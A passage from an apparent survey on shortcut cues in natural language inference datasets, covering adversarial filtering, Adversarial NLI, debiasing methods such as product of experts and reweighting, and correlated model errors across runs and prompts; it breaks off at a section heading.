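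A wider spread on HANS could occur even if filtering works as intended. Inter-example covariance depends on how much reliance on a rule differs between runs. If training on all of SNLI leads nearly every run to follow the constituent rule, accuracy is low and fairly stable. Training on filtered data may weaken this tendency without teaching the model an alternative, so some runs follow the rule and others don't. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't cover lexical overlap, where the models were already mostly right. Testing it would require many more seeds and the covariances between individual examples, which Zhou and colleagues computed for models trained on unfiltered data.

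### Cues that filtering reverses

Gururangan and colleagues tried removing the easy examples from the training data two years before AFLite's results on SNLI, and their first experiments made them doubt the idea. One problem is that deletion can reverse a cue, as it does in the hard subset. Suppose "no" occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 800 are contradictions, 100 are neutral and 100 are entailed. If a filter removes 760 of the contradictions as too easy, only 40 remain, alongside the 100 neutral and 100 entailed hypotheses. A model trained on the remainder can learn to treat "no" as a sign against contradiction, so its answers on examples that contain the word can again be correlated.

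AFLite partly protects against this because it trains new classifiers in every round. If a reversed cue made examples easy to predict, the next round would remove them. But the threshold of 0.75 lets weaker cues through. In the invented example, guessing "neutral" whenever "no" appears is right 42% of the time, so an example would be removed only if it contained several such cues pointing to the same label.

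Models can also learn something true from easy examples. An example with "dog" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis is easy, but an NLI model should know that dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact doesn't make any single example wrong. The problem is that cues are unevenly distributed across labels, so they would rather balance the cues than delete easy examples. Later filters based on the *z*-test take this approach further.

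### Contested labels and shared errors

A filtered test set might also be unfair to some models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 adversaries, from a very small relative of BERT to the large versions of DeBERTa. They filtered only the validation sets and trained AFLite's classifiers only on training examples. They then tested models fine-tuned as usual on the full training data, separate from the copies that supplied the embeddings.

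Stronger adversaries left harder examples. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. Phang and colleagues note that this is partly expected, since nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45% on the filtered NLI sets, where a few answers can move a model several places. Even so, a test that ranks models inconsistently is of little use for comparing them.

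Filtering also selected examples whose labels people dispute. Average agreement among MultiNLI's five annotators was 88.5% on the full validation set and 73.2% on the examples left by the strongest adversary. Agreement was about 91% on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round. The drop from 88.5% to 73.2% is more than half the largest possible drop, because every accepted label has at least three of the five votes and agreement therefore can't be lower than 60%.

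As models improve, adversarial filtering should leave a larger share of ambiguous examples. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MultiNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested, got wrong, and found that all 40 were open to interpretation to some degree. A filter built on such a model would keep these examples and discard most of the clear ones.

Phang and colleagues' most informative result about correlated predictions is that a tested model usually fell several places in the ranking when it came from the same pretrained model as the adversary. No such model rose, and the only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

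This penalty is evidence of shared errors. Suppose, to simplify, that a filter keeps exactly the examples the adversary gets wrong. Let $a$ be the tested model's accuracy on the full set and $b$ the adversary's, and let $c$ measure how far the two models tend to be right on the same examples. More precisely, $c$ is the share that both get right minus $ab$, the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The tested model's accuracy on the examples that remain is

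$$\frac{a - (ab + c)}{1 - b} = a - \frac{c}{1 - b}$$

Filtering out the examples an adversary model gets right lowers a tested model's accuracy only to the extent that the two models share errors more often than chance. If both models are 90% accurate before filtering ($a = b = 0.9$) and their errors are independent, the tested model still scores 90% afterward. If $c$, the covariance of their errors, is 0.05, it scores 40%. If the two models make exactly the same errors, $c$ is 0.09 and the tested model scores zero.

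Mislabelled and ambiguous examples account for some of the shared errors, but they should hurt every good model about equally, so something else must cause the extra loss for models built on the adversary's own base model. The most likely cause is the pretrained model, since the two copies were fine-tuned differently. This would fit the MultiBERTs experiment, where models from the same pretraining also gave the same answers more often. Random changes in rank among closely scored models can't easily explain the penalty, because they would have moved some models up.

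The strength of the adversary model matters more than whether it shares a base with the model being tested. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, BERT scored 61.8% on SNLI filtered with BERT and 57.0% on SNLI filtered with RoBERTa.

Filtering with one copy of a pretrained model collects examples on which other runs from the same model also fail, so those runs' scores can be both low and stable. These shared errors are a form of agreement between models, not covariance between examples.

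### Writing examples against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected new examples instead of filtering old ones, creating a dataset usually called ANLI. A Mechanical Turk worker received a short passage and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but fooled the adversary model. The worker immediately saw the model's probabilities. If the model predicted the label correctly, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the examples that fooled the model.

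One passage, for instance, explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" contradicts it, but the adversary answered "entailment". Nearly all the hypothesis's words occur in the passage, so the adversary may have followed the overlap rule.

Workers wrote hypotheses against a different adversary in each of three rounds. The first was BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second and third were groups of RoBERTa models, whose training data also included the examples from earlier rounds. Workers found confirmed errors in 18.3% of their attempts in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The test sets hold 3,200 examples in total, all of them confirmed errors. The 162,865 training examples also include hypotheses that the adversary classified correctly.

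After training on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI, the models still did poorly on the new tests:

| Model | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

On ANLI, RoBERTa beat XLNet by six points in the round that workers wrote against BERT, but lost to it in both rounds they wrote against RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found the same disadvantage for the adversary model in filtered datasets. They also tested models on ANLI after training them only on SNLI and MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance in rounds 2 and 3, while most of the other models scored near chance.

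ANLI also provides evidence on whether models trained with different random seeds make the same errors. In rounds 2 and 3, the program tested each attempt against one RoBERTa model picked at random from a group trained with different seeds, so a hypothesis had to fool only one of them. RoBERTa with the same training data got only 19.3% of the round 2 test and 20.4% of the round 3 test right, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing. If the models had made unrelated errors, most of the others would have answered correctly. Nie and colleagues conclude that workers found weaknesses common to this type of model. The figures may include the models that the workers fooled, which would lower them somewhat, but accuracy this far below chance means that the models shared most of these errors.

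### Cues that remain in Adversarial NLI

Adversarial collection should discourage the cues found in SNLI, because a worker who begins a contradiction with "nobody" will not fool a model that has learned them. It seems to have done so in ANLI, where RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses alone scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. The round 2 score is 2.6 standard errors below chance, which suggests that some of the old cues predict the wrong label there.

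New cues replaced the old ones in ANLI. When Nie and colleagues trained the hypothesis-only model on ANLI, it scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. They mention negation in contradictions as one likely cue, and length may be another. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) gives average lengths of 11.4 words for contradictions, 10.3 for entailed hypotheses and 9.4 for neutral ones, whereas in SNLI the neutral hypotheses are the longest. But the lengths overlap so much that length must be a weak cue.

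Some cues may be specific to individual writers. To check, Nie and colleagues reserved part of the test set for workers who wrote nothing in the training data. They call the difference between scores on this part and on the whole test set negligible, but for BERT it grew with each round of ANLI added to the training data. BERT trained without ANLI did equally well on both (19.9% and 19.8%). It scored 0.8 points lower on the new writers' examples with one round of ANLI, 1.4 points lower with two, and 4.2 points lower with all three. RoBERTa scored 4.0 points lower with all three rounds. The models could be learning the habits of particular writers, though the new writers' examples may also just be harder.

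Training on ANLI doesn't seem to stop models from relying on the older shortcuts, either. Adding it to RoBERTa's training data raised accuracy on the Stress Test's numerical examples from 62.1% to 80.6%. But accuracy barely changed on SNLI's hard subset (84.5% to 84.7%), the negation test (61.9% to 62.2%) and the word overlap test (67.9% to 67.4%). Nie and colleagues list negation and word overlap among the tests that ANLI particularly helps, but these results don't support that.

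### Scores since 2019

Models have improved on ANLI, but those tested still make many errors. Madaan and colleagues tested six base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with a few worked examples in the prompt, and none exceeded 70% on round 3. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported averages over the three rounds of 71.4% for GPT-4o, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering and was tested on a smaller sample. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on ANLI averages 56.1%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so the best score now may be considerably higher.

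ANLI hypotheses still contain the kinds of cues found in earlier datasets. A simple word-counting classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on the hypotheses alone scored between 42.0% and 43.1% on each round. When they removed the premises in rounds 2 and 3, most of the language models lost 8 to 14 points less on the examples this classifier got right than on the rest. They take this as a sign that the models use the same weak cues. Another possible explanation is that some hypotheses are likely or unlikely in themselves, so a model with broad world knowledge can guess their labels without a premise.

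A lack of cues is probably not what makes ANLI hard for current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built a small set of new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For 148 of them, they told the language models that wrote the hypotheses to avoid the best-known cues, and a classifier trained on MultiNLI hypotheses scored only 41.9% on these examples. All eight models they tested got 93% to 98% of them right. The set contains only pairs on which volunteers agreed with the intended label, so it is cleaner than most. Still, the models could draw these inferences without the cues, so ANLI's difficulty must come largely from its long passages, its sums and dates, and the fact that a model had already got each test example wrong.

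ANLI's examples may still fall into groups that models get right or wrong together. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, recorded which of 1,200 ANLI examples each of 12 language models answered correctly. They then shuffled each model's results among the examples, which keeps its overall accuracy but breaks any link between examples. By several measures, though not all, results on different examples were more alike before shuffling than after. The ANLI workers' explanations of why the adversary had failed, for instance that it couldn't do addition, predicted which examples went together, but similar wording didn't.

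This shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. Two easy examples that all 12 models get right will look alike even if they have nothing else in common, and so will two hard sums. The comparison also uses different models, which vary in size and training, so it can't show whether repeated runs of one model would get the same groups of ANLI examples right or wrong together.

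## Debiased training and debiased data

Filtering discards much of a dataset, and adversarial collection needs people to write new examples. Debiasing methods try to avoid both problems. Some keep the original examples but change how much a model learns from each one, and others add computer-written examples in which the cues don't predict the label. Researchers usually judge these methods by accuracy on examples where a cue points to the wrong label. That accuracy can rise even as scores vary more between training runs, and neither the accuracy nor the variation in scores directly measures the covariance between examples.

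### Training alongside a cue-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small model that sees only the cues, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They then freeze it and train the main model alongside it. For each label, they add the two models' log-probabilities and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

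$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Here $p$ holds the main model's probabilities and $b$ holds the cue-only model's. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which is why the method is called "product of experts". Training computes the loss from the combined prediction but updates only the main model. At test time, the main model is used without the cue-only model.

Suppose a hypothesis begins with "nobody" and its label is contradiction. The cue-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and each of the other labels 0.05, while the untrained main model gives all three labels one third. In ordinary training, the error signal on the right label (the gap between its probability and 1) would be 0.67. With the product, the probability of the right label is

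$$\frac{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.9$$

so the error signal falls to 0.10. If the label were entailment, its combined probability would be only 0.05 and the signal would rise to 0.95. The exception to the cue now has more than nine times as much influence as the example that fits it.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed the same rule at about the same time and analysed its gradient. As the cue-only model's probability for the right label, $b$, approaches 1, the amount the main model learns from the example approaches zero. When the cue-only model gives every label the same probability, training proceeds as usual. Debiased focal loss, a variant from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), multiplies each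 example's loss by $(1-b)^2$. In the "nobody" example the multiplier is 0.01, which cuts the signal to 0.007.

Clark and colleagues tested the product on HANS with a cue-only model that used word overlap. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. They noticed large differences between runs and suspected that combining the models might add to the instability.

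### Deletion and over-correction

Product of experts reduces the influence of easy examples, while filtering deletes them. In experiments with BERT, He and colleagues compared the two methods, using cue-only models to decide which MultiNLI examples were easy. The table gives accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS, calculated from their F1 scores.

| Training method | Cue-only model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
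|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 84.5% | 99% | 4% |
| Deletion | hand-picked features | 51.7% | 5% | 96% |
| Product of experts | hand-picked features | 81.7% | 87% | 62% |
| Product of experts | hypothesis only | 84.3% | 96% | 69% |

The hand-picked features include overlap, negation and length. Removing training examples whose labels these features predict reversed the shortcut, so BERT answered "non-entailment" to nearly everything. Product of experts mostly avoided this, but it lowered accuracy more for a weaker model. With the same features, DAM's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 72.2% to 58.8%.

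The last row is odd because the largest gain came from using a hypothesis-only model, which can't detect overlap between the sentences. The results from He and colleagues don't include the variation between runs. McCoy and colleagues' 100 ordinary BERT runs ranged from 5% to 55% on the same non-entailed examples, so the difference between 62% and 69% may be due to the random seed. Both figures are above that range, so some of the improvement over ordinary training is probably real.

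Product of experts can also over-correct. Its justification assumes that, once the label is known, the cue is independent of everything else in the example. In that case, with equally common labels,

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{example}) \propto p(\text{label} \mid \text{rest}) \times p(\text{label} \mid \text{cue})$$

The cue-only model supplies the second factor, which leaves the first for the main model to learn.

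Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding one marker to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis and another to the end. The start marker usually indicated the label if the end marker was "0", but was random if the end marker was "1". The cue-only model received only the start marker, so it made confident but useless predictions on the "1" examples, and the main model learned to cancel them out. When tested alone on such examples, the main model gave the label suggested by the start marker an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

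They fixed this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the cue-only model on each example, a method they call learned-mixin. The average probability returned to 34.5%. On HANS, however, learned-mixin raised BERT's accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 5.5 for the simple product. A drawback of learning the weight is that the main model can set it to zero and learn the cue itself.

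### Removing cues from the hypothesis representation

Another approach tries to remove label cues from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from a task that hypothesis cues cannot solve, which is to predict the premise $P$ from the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log p(y \mid P, H) + \log p(P \mid H) - \log p(y \mid H)$$

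They treat the middle term as constant. The remaining terms reward the model for predicting the label from both sentences and penalise it for predicting the label from the hypothesis alone.

One debiasing method attaches a second classifier, the adversary, to the part of the model that encodes the hypothesis and trains it to predict the label from that encoding. The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with the sign reversed, so each step makes the label harder to recover. A second version replaces some premises with random ones and again reverses the gradient.

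Both versions succeeded on a toy dataset in which the answer was "true" if two letters matched. The training hypotheses also contained an extra "c" whenever the answer was "true". An ordinary model relied on the "c" and scored 50% on a test set without it, whereas both versions reached 100% when the penalty was strong enough.

The results on real data were weaker. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. The adversary improved accuracy on nine of them, but mostly by less than two points, even though the researchers chose the penalty separately for most test sets using development data from the same source. On SNLI's hard subset, where cues in the hypothesis are most misleading, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3% with the adversary and to 55.6% with random premises.

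One likely reason is that "nobody" is both a cue to the label and part of the sentence's meaning, so an encoder that hides it from the adversary also hides it from the classifier, which needs it. He and colleagues argue similarly for keeping such words and correcting their association with the labels. The method also requires encoding the hypothesis separately, as InferSent does, whereas BERT takes both sentences as one input.

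An adversary can also fail because it is too weak to find the remaining cues. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) concludes only that such techniques "may help". *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) uses several adversaries at once and a stricter check. After training, it freezes the encoder, trains 20 new classifiers to recover the label from the hypothesis, and reports the accuracy of the best one.

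### Lower confidence on easy examples

Product of experts makes a model learn less from easy examples. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) attribute most of the method's loss of ordinary accuracy to this. When they put the cue-only model back at test time, BERT recovered its MultiNLI accuracy, but its HANS score returned to its original level.

Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but lowers the confidence that the model should have in easy ones. They train one BERT normally as a teacher and record its probabilities $\hat{p}$ for each training example. They then flatten these according to $\beta$, the cue-only model's probability for the right label:

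$$S(\hat{p}, \beta)_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

A second BERT learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities. If the teacher gives the right label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, and $\beta$ is also 0.9, the new targets are about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The right label still has the highest target, but only by a small margin. If the cue points to another label and $\beta$ is 0.05, the target for the right label is still about 0.89.

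Confidence regularisation raised mean accuracy on HANS over five runs from 61.1% to 69.1%, about the same as product of experts (69.2%). It did not lower accuracy on MultiNLI, whereas product of experts lost 1.6 points on the matched test set. Part of the gain on HANS has little to do with cues, since training the second BERT on the teacher's unflattened probabilities already raised accuracy to 64.4%.

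The standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points for ordinary BERT, 1.2 with confidence regularisation and 2.6 with product of experts. The increase for product of experts may be chance, since there were only five runs of each. If the 30,000 answers varied independently, the standard deviation would be at most 0.27 points, so answers still vary together under both debiasing methods. These figures do not show whether they do so mainly among examples with the same cue.

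Utama and colleagues also tested the methods on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the pairs with different meanings from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on true paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%. Confidence regularisation changed both accuracies much less, to 19.8% and 91.0%. Part of a method's gain on examples with a misleading cue can therefore come from making the model give the opposite answer more often.

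### Reweighting the training examples

Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing cues across the labels instead of deleting easy examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, do this by weighting each example by

$$w = \frac{1}{p(y \mid h)}$$

where $p(y \mid h)$ is the probability of the correct label given only the hypothesis. Suppose 100 hypotheses share a cue, and 90 are contradictions, 5 neutral and 5 entailed. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each of the others 1/0.05, so the total weight for every label is 100 and the cue no longer predicts anything.

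The rarest examples get the largest weights, so small errors in the estimated probabilities matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues therefore smooth the weights. With one of the milder settings, DIIN's accuracy on SNLI's hard subset rose from 73.8% to 76.0%, but its accuracy on all of SNLI fell from 87.0% to 83.6%. On MultiNLI, no setting improved the hard subset. Reweighting did raise the MultiNLI model's accuracy on JOCI, from 41.2% to as much as 48.8%. JOCI is a dataset with computer-generated pairs in which MultiNLI's cues tend to mislead.

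Liu and colleagues removed SNLI training examples that contained any phrase strongly tied to one label, and used random samples of the same size as a control. They tested the models on two groups of examples, those whose phrases all pointed to the right label and those whose phrases all pointed to a wrong one. With 43.8% of the data left, deletion narrowed InferSent's accuracy gap between the groups from 40.9 to 24.9 points. Most of that reduction came from a 10.5-point drop in accuracy on the first group, while accuracy on the second rose by only 5.5 points.

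Despite its title, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses a form of reweighting. It divides each example's loss by the hypothesis-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5, where confidence is the highest probability that model gives any label, correct or not. An entailed hypothesis containing "nobody" therefore gets the same low weight as a contradictory one, although the entailed example is the one that would teach the main model not to trust the cue.

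The study's main result is a drop in bias agreement, the share of examples for which the full model and the hypothesis-only model give the same answer. On SNLI, it fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy barely changed (89.3% to 89.1%).

A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter is right, so lower agreement is not always better. The study gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If it were 57.7%, a full model with 89.1% accuracy on the same examples would have to agree with it at least 46.8% of the time, so the reported agreement of 45.00% would be impossible. If it were 45.8%, the reported agreement would be about what a perfect model would have.

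The result is still limited. A hypothesis-only model with 45.8% accuracy misses many of SNLI's cues, since the same type of network scored 61.6% in Román Jaimes's experiment. On 150 test examples with both negation and high word overlap, the reweighted model scored 82.7% and the ordinarily trained model scored 78.9%, a difference of about six examples. The study doesn't report how much the scores varied between random seeds.

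### Generating examples and rejecting cues

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues change the training data but not the training method. They fine-tune GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis in that order. To discourage wrong labels, they also train it to make each hypothesis unlikely under the two incorrect labels. They then discard generated examples for which a RoBERTa model has low confidence in the label.

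The next step, *z*-filtering, builds the new dataset in batches. It uses the *z*-statistic of Gardner and colleagues to find the features most strongly tied to each label in the data accepted so far. These features can be words, word pairs, hypothesis length, overlap with the premise or the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. The filter rejects any new example that combines one of these features with the label tied to that feature. Because it recalculates the statistics after each batch, it can respond to new cues as they form.

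GPT-2 had learned SNLI's cues so well that the filter would have rejected about 85% of its SNLI-style examples. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further to avoid the features that led to rejection.

BERT trained on the filtered and generated MultiNLI data averaged 67.7% on HANS, up 13.3 points from 54.4%. Ordinary BERT started higher in the product-of-experts experiments, at 61.1% in Utama and colleagues' and 62.4% in Clark and colleagues', which makes the gain from that method look smaller. The best debiased BERT in each of the three studies scored about 69%. Wu and colleagues reached that score by combining their data with product of experts.

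| Model and training data | HANS, mean | HANS, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, MultiNLI | 54.4% | 2.6 |
| BERT-base, MultiNLI plus filtered generated data | 62.6% | 5.9 |
| BERT-base, filtered MultiNLI plus filtered generated data | 67.7% | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 75.7% | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI plus filtered generated data | 78.7% | 2.3 |

Each row covers five runs. The spread increased for BERT and decreased slightly for RoBERTa, but none of these changes is large enough to rule out chance.

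Training on the filtered and generated data raised BERT's accuracy on SNLI's hard subset from 80.3% to 82.8%, but lowered its accuracy on SNLI as a whole by 2.4 points. The standard deviation of its hard-subset accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.15 points, a drop just short of statistical significance. Zhou and colleagues had found little covariance on the hard subset even with ordinary training, so debiasing had little covariance to remove there.

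### Counterfactual premises

A more direct way to break a cue is to pair the same hypothesis with two premises that give it different labels. Román Jaimes selected SNLI examples with telltale phrases such as "nobody is" and had GPT-5 mini edit each premise slightly to change the label. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" became false because, in the new premise, the boys' trampoline was indoors. Two language models had to approve each rewrite. In a validation set built this way, the share of "nobody is" hypotheses labelled contradiction fell from 100% to 50%.

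Training ELECTRA-small further on these pairs alone lowered its SNLI accuracy from 89.4% to 84.1%. Román Jaimes therefore added an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, newly sampled for each pass through the data, which kept accuracy at 88.4%. Consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%.

Before this training, the model got 81.6% of the individual examples in the test pairs right. Its consistency was 63.5%, so it must have got exactly one version right in 36.2% of pairs and neither in 0.3%. Nearly all failures are therefore consistent with the model giving both versions the same answer. The extra training roughly halved the share of pairs with exactly one right answer, to 18.6%.

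This is good evidence of less reliance on these particular cues, but weaker evidence about others, because the test pairs come from the same process and also target the strongest phrases. Consistency also differs from inter-example covariance because it compares two answers within one run, and Román Jaimes reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

### Cues that become easier to extract

Debiasing may improve a model's answers without removing the information it previously misused. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT with several debiasing methods, froze it, and trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on its internal representations. One probe was trained to detect whether every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise, and another to detect negative words in the hypothesis.

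Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily a probe can extract a cue, so they also measured compression. They calculated how many bits it takes to transmit the probe's correct answers to someone who already has the representations, and compared this with the number needed for random guessing. A compression of 4 means the representations cut the message to a quarter of its length. Higher compression means the cue is easier to extract.

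For complete word overlap on MultiNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0 with product of experts. It reached 4.9 with a version of debiased focal loss that also gave some of the best HANS scores. Strengthening the focal loss made the overlap even easier to extract. Changes were much smaller on average in probes for nine general sentence properties, such as tense and length.

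In one exception, confidence regularisation on SNLI improved accuracy on HANS but lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2. Across methods, better performance on difficult examples correlated with easier extraction in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant by itself.

The finding is compatible with the gains in accuracy, because a model may have to detect high overlap to avoid answering "entailment" whenever it occurs. The over-correction in Clark and colleagues' experiment is a clear example, since the main model had to infer the cue-only model's prediction in order to cancel it. Mendelson and Belinkov also note that easily accessible information about negation may be useful. But models tend to use features that are easy to extract, so further training on biased data could quickly restore the shortcut,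 a risk that Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments do not test.

### What the spread between runs implies

None of these debiasing studies divided the variance of its scores into independent variance and inter-example covariance, so none measured how debiasing affects covariance. Mendelson and Belinkov trained each model with five seeds and reported accuracy on the 5,000 non-entailed HANS examples for each of two overlap rules, so their results allow a rough estimate. The last column gives the correlation between answers that would produce the observed spread, calculated with the equal-correlation formula.

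| Training data and HANS rule | Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, lexical overlap | Standard | 38.9% | 18.8 | 0.15 |
| | Product of experts | 65.3% | 4.8 | 0.01 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 67.4% | 9.7 | 0.04 |
| SNLI, lexical overlap | Standard | 48.4% | 6.3 | 0.02 |
| | Product of experts | 65.0% | 10.9 | 0.05 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 69.1% | 9.7 | 0.04 |
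| SNLI, subsequence | Standard | 2.4% | 1.1 | 0.005 |
| | Product of experts | 7.9% | 4.4 | 0.03 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 21.0% | 18.9 | 0.22 |

Mean accuracy rises every time, but the spread sometimes narrows and sometimes widens. Product of experts narrowed it to about a quarter of its size on the lexical overlap examples with MultiNLI training, and widened it with SNLI training. Only the narrowing is large enough to be significant in a single comparison.

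The subsequence rule gives the clearest result. After ordinary SNLI training, nearly every run followed the rule nearly every time, so accuracy was low and stable. Debiased focal loss raised the average to 21.0% and made the standard deviation 17 times as large, too large a change to be due to chance. It apparently reduced some runs' reliance on the rule much more than others'. Weakening a shortcut that all runs share can therefore make their answers more correlated.

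These estimates average over all pairs of examples within a rule, and five runs are too few to measure the correlations precisely. The estimates also leave out any negative covariance between examples where the rule is right and examples where it is wrong. To measure that covariance, researchers would need each run's answers to individual examples, which they could record without changing the debiasing methods.

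## Correlated answers in current language models and the error bars on test scores

Developers usually train a large language model once and release that copy, which people use by writing prompts. The 100 BERT runs gave different answers because each had its own weights. A prompted model has the same weights every time, so it follows any shortcut to the same degree on every attempt. Differences between training runs therefore can't make its answers covary. Correlation can still come from the random sampling of answers, the prompt, or comparing several models.

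### Repeated answers from one model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a program usually picks among them at random, so the answer to a question can change between attempts. Ali had models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answer the same questions 30 to 100 times. Each pass fills one row of a correctness matrix, laid out like the earlier table of runs and examples.

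The test keeps only the questions that the model gets right in 5% to 95% of passes, since the others hardly vary, and computes the correlation between each pair. It then computes the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation follows common patterns. If the questions are unrelated, every true eigenvalue is 1. If $n$ questions all have correlation $\kappa$ with one another, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + (n-1)\kappa$, the same expression as the design effect. A large group of correlated questions can therefore produce a large eigenvalue even if no single pair has a noticeable correlation.

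With a limited number of passes, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1. For $N$ unrelated questions and $K$ passes, both large, the eigenvalues stay below about

$$\lambda_+ = \left(1 + \sqrt{N/K}\right)^2$$

For 173 questions and 100 passes, this upper edge is 5.36. An eigenvalue above the edge is evidence that the answers to some questions are right or wrong in the same passes. Because the edge is exact only for very large matrices, Ali also compared each result with 1,000 simulated matrices of independent answers.

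The table gives some of the results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. With shared worked examples, every question in a pass came after the same five solved questions, and each pass had a new set of five.

| Model | What the questions in a pass shared | Questions kept | Upper edge | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | nothing (separate seeds) | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 |
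| Llama-3-8B | worked examples | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | nothing (separate seeds) | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | random seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | worked examples | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 |

In all 12 experiments with separate seeds, including some on sentence completion and school mathematics, the largest eigenvalue was below the edge. We would expect this, so the result mainly confirms that the software didn't introduce a hidden link between answers.

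A shared seed gives every question in a pass the same random numbers. If these favour the letter B, they favour it in every question, so the model does better on questions whose answer is B and worse on the rest. These gains and losses cancelled in Qwen's total score, which varied from pass to pass no more than it would have if the answers were independent. Looking only at that variation would have missed the correlation.

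Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters in the worked examples, and its total score varied more than it would have if its answers were independent. Qwen didn't copy the letters, but its answers were more alike in passes that shared a worked example.

The same could happen with cues in NLI. In the experiment by Elazar and colleagues, adding three worked examples to the prompt made GPT-3 respond much less to a changed premise. If different worked examples change a model's reliance on a cue by different amounts, its answers to test questions with that cue should covary across prompts. None of Ali's experiments used NLI data, so this remains untested.

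Ali's test would probably miss a rare cue. When Ali planted a correlation among only nine questions, the test detected it in at most a quarter of simulations. At the greatest strength simulated, any two of the nine questions had a correlation of about 0.1, which gives a true eigenvalue of 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8, well inside the range that noise produces. The phrase "nobody is" appears in about one in 300 SNLI hypotheses, so a test set of 2,700 examples would contain about nine. This weakness matters little when every answer has its own seed, but a shared prompt could correlate the answers to a few examples without the test detecting it.

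### A preference for one answer letter

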